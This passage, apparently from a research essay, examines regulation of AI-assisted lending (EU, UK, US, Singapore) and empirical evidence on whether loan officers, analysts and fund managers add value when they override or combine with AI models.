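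Other lawyers read the review similarly. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes the review's warning that the rules may come under increasing strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the Senior Managers regime to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. It also expects a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026. The FCA says that regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, help it keep pace with AI.

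The clarification matters because of the word "reasonably". A head of lending can reasonably be expected to know what her officers do, but regulators have less experience of what she should know about an agent that handles thousands of cases and changes how it does so from week to week. If they expect too little of her, she can blame the software, and if they expect too much, few sensible people will take the job.

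### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative models and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. This scope is broader than that of the American guidance. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance on agents.

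Firms should meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on testing, human oversight and staff skills by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

Each firm will keep an inventory of its AI systems that records how it may use each one and who is accountable. It will also assess each system's risk, considering the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy it has given the system. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that credit decisions need stricter scrutiny because they can unfairly deny people a service. Simple policies, such as a ban on entering client data, are enough for AI that proofreads emails.

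MAS paid unusually close attention to the decision-maker's state of mind in the draft guidelines it published for consultation in November 2025. Under the draft, human oversight should take account of automation bias and *decision fatigue*, the decline in judgement after many decisions in a row, and firms should document interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. If the final guidelines keep that wording, a supervisor could ask how many files the officer had already decided that day when she reached Maria's.

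The draft also rated each system's risk partly by how much the firm relies on it. A bank might claim low reliance because an officer approves every refusal, but its records would contradict that claim if they showed her approving nearly all of them within seconds.

These are MAS's expectations of firms, and they do not give Maria a right to demand anything. MAS guidelines are not law either, though MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm.

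### Eight seconds or twenty minutes

Suppose the officer had instead spent twenty minutes on the file, had the power to approve the loan, and refused it because she thought the car payments would take up too much of Maria's salary. The table compares how the rules would probably apply to the two refusals.

| Rules | Confirmed in eight seconds | Refused after twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Probably an automated decision. The bank needs one of the three exceptions, and Maria can demand a person and an explanation. | Probably the officer's decision, so Article 22 does not apply. Maria can still ask for a review under the credit directive. |
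| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Did the officer have the training, authority and support to disagree? Maria can ask what part the score played. | The same questions, with easier answers for the bank. Maria keeps the right to an explanation. |
| US credit law | The bank must name the factors that produced the score, including the missed payments. | The bank must give the officer's reason if that is why it refused. |
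| UK law | Probably no meaningful human involvement. Did the bank tell Maria and let her contest the refusal? Did the head of lending know about the eight seconds? | A human decision, so those safeguards do not apply. The head of lending still answers for how the bank lends. |
| Singapore's guidelines | Does the bank's risk rating reflect how heavily it relies on the model? Do its controls deal with hurried approvals? | The bank relies on the model less and can show a documented review. |

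The longer review makes it more likely that somebody notices the phone company's mistake, but if nobody does, Maria has fewer rights under EU and British data protection law. In the United States, it could even make her less likely to find the mistake. The bank would truthfully tell her that the payments were too high for her salary, so she would have less reason to check her credit report for errors.

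Regulators would also need to know how long the officer spent on the review. Maria can't tell from the refusal letter, and the officer may honestly remember having looked at the file. The best evidence is the bank's record of when the officer opened the file and when she clicked to submit her decision. A bank that keeps those times can show a regulator whether its reviews are real.

Properly reviewing 200 refusals at twenty minutes each would take a bank about 67 hours, while confirming them at eight seconds each would take 27 minutes. A British bank could instead refuse all 200 by software and tell the applicants that they can contest the decision. If 20 of them did and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 20 hours. In the EU, the bank would first have to show that automation was necessary for the contract, obtain explicit consent or find a law that authorised it.

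In the EU and Britain, the bakery from earlier would have less protection than Maria if its owner ran it as a company. The GDPR and its British equivalent protect people, and the AI Act's high-risk category covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a score for a company would usually fall outside all three. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers business loans, and a bakery with revenue of $1 million or less has much the same right to be given reasons as Maria.

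## Do loan officers with the final say beat the model alone?

A loan officer who spends twenty minutes on a file may satisfy a regulator and still make worse lending decisions than the model alone. When she agrees with the model, her review adds to the bank's costs without changing the decision, so she can improve on the model only by overriding it.

### When an override pays

Let *g* be what the bank gains when an override corrects the model's mistake, and *l* what it loses when an override reverses a correct decision. If a share *q* of the overrides are right, the average override earns *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*).

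Suppose officers make 80 overrides in a year, 30 right and 50 wrong, so *q* is 37.5%. If a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, overrides help only when *q* exceeds one half, and the bank would have done better following the model. But on the bakery's figures, the bank earns $2,400 from a borrower who repays and loses $27,000 on one who defaults, so the result depends on whether officers overrode the model to approve loans or to reject them.

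| What the officer does | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Share that must be right | Result of 30 right, 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an applicant the model would approve | $27,000 | $2,400 | 8.2% | +$690,000 |
| Approves an applicant the model would refuse | $2,400 | $27,000 | 91.8% | −$1,278,000 |

An officer would need great skill to get 30 of 80 overrides right in the first row, because most people the model approves are safe, but she would have to be very bad to get only 30 right in the second. If she approved refused applicants at random, and each had an 11% risk of default, she would be right 89% of the time and the bank would still lose money. A manager who hears that officers are right in 89% of their overrides therefore learns very little unless she also knows whether they were approving people the model refused or refusing people it approved.

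The gains from overrides must also cover the cost of reviewing the files on which the officer agreed with the model. If officers read 300 files at $200 each and change 80 of the decisions, those 80 changes must earn an average of $750 each for the bank to break even. Few studies of lending report such a breakdown, but Tian Lu, who studied loan decisions in the field, describes the same pattern in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026): the model was already very accurate, and the gains came from a small set of cases in which people corrected its errors.

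### Underwriters against software

The simplest experiment randomly assigns some loan applications to people and others to software. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes a large American car lender that did this for a time after launching software in 2013 that could decide without an underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. Lenders usually give easy applications to software and hard ones to people, so without random assignment the software would look better than it is.

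Loans underwritten by people had an average profitability of 26.4%. Loans underwritten by the software were 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 points (6.8%) lower. Part of the extra profit came from the software charging about 0.44 points more interest. The difference in the lender's total profit could be smaller than these per-loan averages suggest, because several lenders compete for the same buyer and the underwriters' cheaper offers may have won more loans.

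An agency problem explains some of the gap. The lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, and charged them more. Suppose a high-risk buyer wants $25,200 for a $20,000 car, which is 126%. If the underwriter trims the loan by $300, she can offer a better rate and is more likely to win the deal. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters made many loans just under 125%, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates than the software charged. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' loans. Its advantage in profitability there was 7.5 points, nearly three times the average.

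The other part of the gap came from difficult files. *Rise of the Machines*, in its 2025 journal version, reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for the usual arrangement, in which software settles the clear cases and people get the rest, because underwriters at this lender trailed the software most on the cases that a bank would normally send to them.

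However, the experiment compared people alone with software alone, so none of these underwriters was overriding a model. An officer who starts from the model's estimate might avoid many of the mistakes she would make without it.

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines where loan officers go wrong, using data from a large Chinese lender to small businesses that assigned borrowers to officers at random. Officers saw each borrower's personal details and accounts, could phone for more information, and then decided on the loan. Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment from the hard information alone. For the remaining loans, Liu estimated that profit would have been at least 38% higher if the larger loans had gone to the borrowers the model rated most likely to repay. This is a simulation, since no borrower received a loan of the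 size the model suggested.

The officers did much worse than the model with the same facts, partly because they used fewer of them. In the model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, but individual officers used only 25 to 56 and mostly added them up in a simple way. They also overreacted to striking figures, such as a sudden collapse in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Such figures are a real warning sign, as 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had one, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid.

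Yet the officers also knew things the model did not. Liu built a separate model of each officer to predict her decisions from the hard information, and treated whatever it failed to predict as soft information. That remainder might include moods and prejudices, but it strongly predicted how loans would turn out, so much of it must have been knowledge. The striking figures even helped here, because an officer who saw a collapse in cash flow was more likely to find out why.

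Liu then combined the two by training a model only on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. The new model gave more weight to recorded facts that correlated with what those officers had learned, and it did better than either the officers or the original model. This is complementarity, but the officers no longer have the final say, because their loans are used to train a model that makes the decision.

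### A slider for trade credit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes another experiment, which gave people more room to depart from a model's advice. Companies often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which amounts to a short interest-free loan. A platform called Credit2B scores these customers with a neural network and recommends how much credit each should get. In November 2018 the platform gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount if they knew something the model did not. The experiment covered nearly 500,000 borrowers.

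The slider mattered because many lenders had to attach the platform's report to each approval, and moving the slider changed the recommendation in the report. Lenders with the slider began to depart from the model more, by 18% relative to the others. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit toward customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in the portfolios of lenders with a slider than in those of lenders without one. A payment counted as late if a bill that was current one month was up to 30 days overdue the next, which is much milder than a failed bank loan. The gain came almost entirely from private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media page. For private companies with a page on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, the lenders' knowledge made no measurable difference, perhaps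 because the model could already use what those companies published.

Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse. But orders also grew 68% more for lenders with the slider than for the others, and Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders knowingly accepted slow payers in exchange for sales. If so, some overrides that look wrong on a credit report were right for the firm. The model was built to predict late payment, but the person was also trying to make sales, so *g* and *l* should include the profit on the goods.

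The experiment compared more human discretion with less, not a person with a model alone, because lenders without the slider were already departing from the recommendations, some with a manager's permission. Costello and colleagues did not preregister their comparisons between types of borrower, so those findings are less certain than the overall one. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Two months is too short to show whether lenders still use a slider well once it is no longer new to them.

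### A lender that brought its officers back

The closest evidence on loan officers who have the final say comes from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided every application alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and newly hired officers have decided. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the company brought people back because the AI was refusing so many risky borrowers that the company struggled to grow, not because the AI was predicting badly. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer charge these borrowers enough to cover their risk.

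An applicant now applies through an app, the website or a branch, and a customer officer helps collect the information. The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables, including the central bank's credit records, data from outside suppliers and the applicant's personal spending. Its core model combines many small decision trees, and it uses language models and image recognition for some of the material. It produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer, decides, and writes down her reasons.

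The officers often overrode the AI and showed little sign of automation bias. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers also lent more than the AI suggested (about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000), charged lower interest (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and gave borrowers longer to repay (25 months instead of 17).

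Chen and colleagues had to estimate whether these changes made money, because the company knows what it earned on each loan but not what it would have earned by following the AI. In a December 2025 draft, they reported that officers reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, but in the 2026 revision, presented in the slides *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), officers increased it by 0.2%.

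| | December 2025 draft | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate assumed for loans the AI would have refused | The rate in the AI's report | The company's average rate the month before |
| Average profit per loan if the company had followed the AI | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Average profit per loan from the officers' decisions | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Officers' average contribution, as a share of the amount lent | −0.495% | +0.209% |
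| Loans on which officers added profit | 52% | 57% |

Both columns use the same loans and officers' results, and differ only in the assumption about refused applicants. If the AI would have refused a borrower but put 19% in its report, the earlier draft credited it with interest at 19%, as though the borrower would have accepted. The revision assumes instead that the company would have refused the borrower and lent the money to somebody else at the usual rate. The earlier draft used this assumption to check its other results, and the revision made it the main method.

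The new assumption is more sensible, since a borrower might well turn down a loan at 19%. But it fits poorly with the company's reason for bringing officers back, which was that it was refusing too many applicants to be able to grow. Such a lender might not have found other borrowers for the money. If the money had stayed unlent, the AI would have earned almost nothing on 61% of these loans, and the officers would look much better, provided the loans they saved from refusal were profitable on average.

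The company approves a credit line, and the borrower draws on it when needed. Chen and colleagues also assume, at least as importantly, that a borrower with half the credit line would have drawn half as much. In their example, the AI recommended a line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, the borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. They assume that under the AI's terms the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 and the company would have made 3,491, so the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount drawn.

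But the AI's line would have covered the whole 100,000. If the borrower had drawn all of it at the AI's higher rate, the same calculation gives a profit of 6,982 yuan, which means the officer cost the company about 1,049. Chen and colleagues found much weaker results when they applied this assumption across their sample. They consider it unrealistic because people tend to borrow more when their limit is higher, and they are probably right on average. Still, most of the officers' contribution that the December draft could explain came from their lending more, so the estimate of that contribution depends heavily on how much borrowers would have drawn under the AI's limits.

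Liu's deeper objection, in discussion slides also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, is that the method treats a borrower as equally likely to default however much she borrows. A shop owner who could have repaid the 100,000 yuan the AI recommended may default because an officer lent her 200,000. The method counts her as defaulting on the AI's smaller loan too, so the officer's worst kind of mistake is partly blamed on the AI. The same happens if the AI recommended refusing her altogether. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated their analysis on loans that did not default, but leaving out the defaults also leaves out the most expensive overrides.

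So complete repayment records for 18,490 loans don't settle whether the officers were worth employing, since the two drafts support opposite conclusions. In the first draft, officers added profit on 52% of loans but lost money on average, because their worst decisions cost up to 27% of the amount lent and their best gained about 11%.

### What made these officers better or worse

Comparing loans with one another is safer than estimating the average, because an error that affects all loans equally cancels out. In their revision, Chen and colleagues compared loans with a given circumstance to loans without it, controlling for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer.

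| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution, per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +366 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +219 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +215 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours of the day | −233 |
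| Officer approved it around a public holiday | −385 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −481 |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | −596 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | −700 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −998 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1,465 |

The first five rows concern soft information, and the officers' notes give examples. One borrower had a lawsuit pending, but he was the plaintiff. Another's debts had risen because he was renovating the family house, and the work had finished. A third had a son willing to help pay the interest. A form could easily record whether the applicant is suing or being sued, but the son's willingness is harder to record because its value depends on whether the officer believes it.

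Agency problems hurt officers' decisions more than soft information helped them. Officers were more lenient with applicants from their own province. They made worse lending decisions when they had fallen behind, likely because the company showed everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen. Officers also had to judge the customer officers who brought in the applications, which is harder when the customer officers work far away.

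Changing the decision process can reduce favouritism. Yanting Chen and colleagues found that when a lender let an algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it, the gap in lending between local and other borrowers shrank and the gap in defaults did not widen. Only showing officers a score had made no difference.

Officers did worst, relative to the AI, with borrowers who already owed money to other lenders. This is the largest effect in the table and the hardest to interpret. The December draft gave it as evidence that complicated cases overload people. The revision attributes it to algorithm aversion, arguing that the AI is better at such cases and officers should have relied on it. Either explanation could be right. An officer who can't follow how four loans interact needs a clearer summary, while one who understands them and thinks she knows better needs to see her own track record. The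 company can't tell from this result alone which kind of officer it has.

On 1 July 2024 the company changed how it judged its officers. Until then it had no formal policy, and officers who approved many loans tended to get larger bonuses. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on her loans from the previous twelve months.

Soft information became more useful afterwards. The advantage on loans with family support rose from 204 yuan per 100,000 lent to 787, and the penalty for lending to someone from the same province fell from 1,569 to 306. But the penalty for falling behind colleagues rose from 597 yuan to 937, and approvals in the busiest hours, which had been no worse than others, now cost 603 yuan. Officers who have to worry about defaults probably think harder about each file, which is more difficult at the end of a rush.

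The company changed the rule for everyone at once, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed that summer. The study also left out loans that had not matured, which were probably more common among the later loans. All the circumstances in the table together leave most of the difference between good and bad overrides unexplained. Even the regression on borrowers with other loans accounts for only about 2.4% of the variation in the officers' contribution.

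### Officers as insurance against a shock

One argument for keeping loan officers is that they limit the damage when conditions change and the model fails. The studies so far took place in fairly ordinary conditions, but Khoei tested this argument with American car loans made from 2018 to 2022, before and after the pandemic began.

The main comparison uses credit scores at which the share of loans approved by software jumps. At Nissan's finance company, for example, that share was 16 percentage points higher just above a score of 720 than just below it. A buyer who scores 721 is almost the same as one who scores 719, so any difference in how their loans turn out probably comes from whether software or a loan officer decided. Khoei found such jumps at the Nissan and Volkswagen lenders and studied about 180,000 loans near them.

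Khoei found no meaningful difference in defaults between loans approved by software and those approved by underwriters before the pandemic. Afterwards, loans that software approved were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year, 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three.

The estimated 14-point gap in default rates applies to the roughly 8 in every 100 borrowers near a cut-off who went to software only because they scored slightly above the line. Estimates for such a small group can be large and imprecise. Automated loans in general can't have had a default rate 14 points higher, because only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years.

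Khoei found a smaller difference in a broader comparison between lenders that automate everything and lenders that use both software and people. After the pandemic began, defaults at the fully automated lenders rose by 1.2 points more within one year, 1.9 within two and 2.6 within three. This comparison covers borrowers of all kinds, but it is less like an experiment because fully automated lenders may differ from the rest in other ways. The two comparisons have different weaknesses but point in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible.

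The underwriters made smaller loans than the software did, for shorter periods and against a smaller share of the car's value. Khoei thinks they realised that government help had temporarily raised many people's credit scores and that workers in some industries were about to lose their jobs. The software had been trained on years in which neither was true, and it couldn't adjust without new repayment records. Within three years of the shock the gap had narrowed again, probably because lenders had updated their models.

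The harm was greatest among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. Underwriters did worst with similar borrowers in the experiment by Jansen and colleagues. A lender therefore loses money in calm years by letting people judge its riskiest customers, but may save money that way in a crisis. But it has to hire the underwriters before it knows whether a crisis is coming.

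Mixed lenders were short of underwriters, so the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 points. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters, but they raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points more than the mixed lenders did, which shows that they could change some settings quickly.

That weakens the case for reviewing every loan. A credit committee could have set the software, without retraining it, to lend less against each car and for fewer months, as the underwriters did loan by loan. Khoei's results show that it helps to have people who notice a change and tighten the terms, but not that those people must have the final say on individual loans.

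Whether loan officers are worth keeping as insurance depends on how often shocks come. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a year like the bakery's and has officers review 300 of the files at $200 each, or $60,000 a year. Suppose too that in a normal year the officers' mistakes lead to three more defaults than the model would have had, at $29,400 each, or $88,200. If the officers prevent 26 defaults in a shock year, which is Khoei's 2.6 points applied to 1,000 loans, they save the bank about $764,000 that year.

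With two shock years in ten, the officers save about $1.53 million and cost $1.31 million, so the bank comes out slightly ahead. With only one, they save $764,000 and cost $1.39 million. The 2.6-point figure comes from car loans and may not apply to bakeries, but the calculation shows why two sensible banks could disagree about giving officers the final say.

### The loans nobody made

All of these studies can follow only loans that were made. When an officer at the Chinese company refused an applicant whom the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to show whether the officer was right. By the earlier arithmetic, such overrides are profitable even if they are right only about one time in twelve, so leaving them out may make the officers look worse than they were.

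It may also make soft information look more useful than it was. Officers approve the loan when they hear good news about a family's support and refuse it when they hear bad news, so the study mainly includes applicants with encouraging stories. Liu suggests that the company report how many applicants the AI approved and officers refused. If fewer than 5% fall into this group, the problem is small, but if 20% or 30% do, the findings need much stronger warnings.

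A bank can learn more by lending to some people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 200 randomly chosen applicants like the bakery, each with an 11% risk of default, it would expect 22 defaults and a loss of about $167,000. Chance alone could move the measured default rate by about four points either way, so even this expensive test would give only a rough answer. But it would show whether the applicants officers wanted to approve did better than the rest, which no amount of data on approved loans can show.

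These studies also cover a narrow group of lenders. Jansen et al. ran their experiment at one American company, Liu and Chen et al. each used data from one Chinese lender, and the slider study concerned credit between businesses.

Their AI is older still, with the American software dating from 2013 and the neural network behind the slider from 2017. The Zhejiang system uses language models to read some documents, but its officers receive a recommendation and a set of terms, and they can't ask it questions. Better models would leave officers fewer mistakes to correct, so the same overrides would be right less often. Newer AI could also remove part of the officers' advantage, for example by finding the son's offer to help in a transcript of the half-hour interview.

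Su (2025) registered a trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, that would address some of these gaps. The researchers plan to train general-purpose AI models on a bank's past loans, then give the resulting assistant to randomly chosen loan officers. They will compare those officers with officers who have no assistant and with the assistant working alone. The comparison with the assistant alone matters most for deciding who should have the final say, and none of the randomised experiments described here included it.

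## Does human judgement add value in investing once AI does the analysis?

A fund can check its overrides more easily than a bank can, because a share that a manager declines to buy still has a price the next day, while nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The manager who bought $5 million of the pump maker's shares instead of the $10 million the AI proposed gave up $600,000 if the shares then rose 12%, and saved $600,000 if they fell 12%. A firm that saves the AI's proposals can add up these differences to see whether its managers do better than the AI.

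Firms have little reason to publish the total, though, so researchers work from analysts' forecasts, funds' disclosed holdings, and fund returns. This evidence covers people, models and mixtures of the two, but it rarely shows who made the final decision.

### Stock analysts against a model

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2024) compares the target prices that brokerage analysts issued from 2001 to 2018 with the predictions of an "AI analyst", a model the researchers built to forecast share prices twelve months ahead. For each forecast, the model used the company accounts, industry and economic data, and text from company filings available just before the analyst's forecast. It did not use the analysts' own forecasts. The January 2022 draft covers 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts. The model combined several kinds of machine learning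 that predate today's language models.

*Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (Maryland Smith Research, 2024), a summary from Cao's university, reports that the model came closer to the actual price than the analyst did in 54.5% of cases. Some of the analysts' errors were predictable, for instance because incentives bias their forecasts. When the researchers removed the predictable part, the analysts were closer 46.5% of the time instead of 45.5%. On those figures, bias explains only about a fifth of the gap, whereas the 2022 draft put the share at 69%.

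Analysts did better on small companies whose shares trade rarely, companies that depend on research or skilled staff, and companies in financial distress or fast-changing markets. The model did better when there was a lot of public information to read.

The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined model beat the original in 54.8% of forecasts, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the original model's. The analysts and the model complemented each other, but software set the weight given to the analysts' forecasts, and no person had the final say.

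Suppose an AI model's estimates are typically wrong by 20% and an analyst's by 22%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The best fixed weighted average of their estimates puts 62% of the weight on the model and 38% on the analyst, and is typically wrong by about 18.7%. An analyst who sees both estimates and keeps her own is still typically wrong by 22%, and one who always adopts the model's is wrong by 20%. To beat the weighted average, she has to know when to trust the model's estimate and when to trust her own.

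Combining a less accurate forecaster's predictions with the model's improves the result whenever the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the model's typical error to hers, which is 0.91 here. A firm may therefore gain a lot from collecting its analysts' views, even if it would lose money by letting them choose.

Cao and colleagues also ran a test in which analysts did make the final forecast. Data sellers had begun to offer information that takes machine learning to process, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. Analysts who covered the affected companies then improved relative to the model, mainly at brokerages that had been hiring AI staff. The researchers inferred from job advertisements that these analysts had AI help, and could not observe how anyone used it.

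### Mixtures that did no better

Newer studies are less encouraging. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted how new ventures would perform. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, no better than Gemini alone. The same was true for every pairing of a person and a model. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so a person who could question the model while forecasting might have done better.

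*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) reports mixed results from adding human analysts' recommendations to a language model's screen of shares. It compares portfolios by *Sharpe ratio*, which is the return above that of cash divided by how much the return varies. The best portfolio that used the screen without the analysts scored 0.61, the best that used both scored 0.37, and the market scored 0.27. But adding the analysts raised the ratio of every portfolio that set its holdings by the standard method of trading off expected return against risk, in one case from 0.11 to 0.26. The best purely quantitative portfolio, which used neither the screen nor the analysts, scored 1.01. Comparing the best result from each group favours lucky portfolios, so the ranking could change in another period.

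Better models could explain part of the difference from Cao's findings. In the invented example, if a new model were typically wrong by 14% instead of 20%, and the correlation stayed at 0.6, the best weight on the analyst would fall from 38% to about 4%. Her forecasts would be as good as before, but combining them with the model's would barely improve accuracy.

In all of these experiments, software combined the human and AI input. But in *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), analysts wrote their own forecasts with AI's help, and the forecasts became less accurate after they adopted it. The study tests whether the AI filled reports with conflicting signals and whether busy analysts had too little attention to sort them out.

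People may be more useful for catching a model's mistakes than for choosing shares. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three styles of instruction in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. The models misunderstood financial concepts, carried early errors into later steps, and relied on outdated or invented information. They could beat the market with guidance and supervision, and their recommendations were more accurate when based on official filings. A junior analyst could do much of the checking for mistakes without having a view on which shares to buy.

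### The trades that a model can predict

Analysts only make forecasts, while portfolio managers trade. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) studied how predictable those trades are. They trained a neural network designed for sequences on the holdings of 1,706 actively managed American share funds from 1990 to 2023. The network used eight quarters of data on a fund, its shares and the economy to predict whether the manager would add to each holding, cut it or leave it alone in the next quarter. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action.

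The test behind the 71% covered only part of a manager's job. The researchers counted a change of less than 1% as leaving the holding alone, so a manager who sold 90 of her 10,000 shares would be recorded as making no change. They also scored only shares that the fund had held throughout the eight quarters, so the manager's first purchase of the pump maker, probably the decision that took the most judgement, would not have counted.

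Cohen and colleagues then sorted the managers into five groups by how predictable they were. The least predictable group beat similar funds by 0.36% over the next four quarters, and the most predictable group trailed them by 0.42%. The gap of about 0.79 percentage points would be worth nearly $4 million a year to a $500 million fund. The researchers also ranked shares by how well the network predicted managers' trades in them. The least predictable fifth returned 4.24 percentage points a year more than the most predictable fifth. Cohen wrote in an email quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that genuine alpha comes from the trades the model can't predict.

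| Easier to predict | Harder to predict |
|---|---|
| Managers with long tenure | Managers with more of their own money in the fund |
| Managers who run many funds | Funds with larger management teams |
| Older funds | Funds with more competitors |
| Small holdings | The fund's largest holdings |
| Companies with steady cash flow and high payouts to shareholders | Companies with fast growth, heavy research spending or surprising profits |

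If the pattern reflects skill, a firm should let software make routine adjustments to its smaller, long-held positions. The manager could then spend her time on the largest holdings and on companies whose situation is changing. The analysts in Cao's study also did best on companies with a lot of research or in unsettled markets, although the two studies measure different things.

Being unpredictable is not a skill in itself, since a manager who traded by tossing a coin would be very hard to predict and would probably lose money. In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, a set of conference slides on an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Reuter (2025) doubts that unpredictable trades are the ones that take the most effort. A manager who drifts away from her fund's style would look unpredictable beside similar funds, and might earn more just because the other style did well that year. In the 2026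 paper, the gap stays at about 0.8% after adjusting for standard risk factors such as company size, which answers part of this objection.

Reuter also suspects that investors' money moving in and out of a fund makes its trades more predictable and lowers its returns, but Cohen and colleagues found that funds with larger flows were less predictable. Reuter's point that the network predicts only the direction of a trade is harder to answer. It may predict that a manager will buy more of the pump maker's shares, but not whether she will spend $5 million or $10 million, or in which week she will buy. Reuter says he could predict Cohen's presentation style and publishing success but couldn't replicate either.

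Nearly all of the study period predates managers' access to generative AI, and the study includes no observations of managers overriding a model. It identifies the decisions in which a person might add value, but a firm would still have to test whether its own managers do.

### Do funds that use AI earn more?

In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) used a language model to classify more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the US securities regulator between 2012 and 2024. The categories ranged from "AI-Autonomous", in which AI directly drives investment decisions, to filings that mention AI only as a risk. They similarly classified the strategy descriptions of 7,896 American hedge funds, calling a fund "AI-driven" if its description named AI techniques for prediction and generating trading signals.

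People may still make the final decisions at funds with that label. For example, a fund like Man Numeric's, where a committee approves every signal, could meet the definition. The study compares funds that rely heavily on AI with funds that don't say they do, so it cannot compare AI with and without a human final say.

AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, or roughly 6 points a year, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). In later years, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 0.06 points a year, and even funds that had adopted AI early lost it. AI-driven funds also beat "sibling" funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 points a month, which suggests that the extra return came from the strategy and not just from a good firm, though much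 of that lead probably came from the years before 2017.

The lead may have faded because AI-driven funds competed away one another's profits, or because the other funds started using AI without mentioning it in their strategy descriptions. In the second case, AI could be as useful as ever, but the comparison would no longer detect it.

Two studies try to avoid this problem by inferring AI use from what funds buy. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a neural network on accounts, filings, news and earnings call transcripts to predict share returns. They measured how far each American share fund leaned toward the shares the network rated highly. Suppose the pump maker makes up 1% of the market and 3% of a fund. The extra 2 percentage points raise the fund's score if the network predicts that the shares will do well and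 lower it if not. The tenth of funds with the highest scores beat the tenth with the lowest by 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk.

Hu and colleagues credit managers' ability to combine machine learning with their own expertise. Strategies based purely on machine-learning signals trade heavily, which is expensive, yet the funds with high scores traded relatively little. But a manager who never used AI and happened to pick the same shares would get the same score. Fund companies with more AI staff did have higher scores, though the number of AI staff no longer predicted returns once the researchers took the scores into account.

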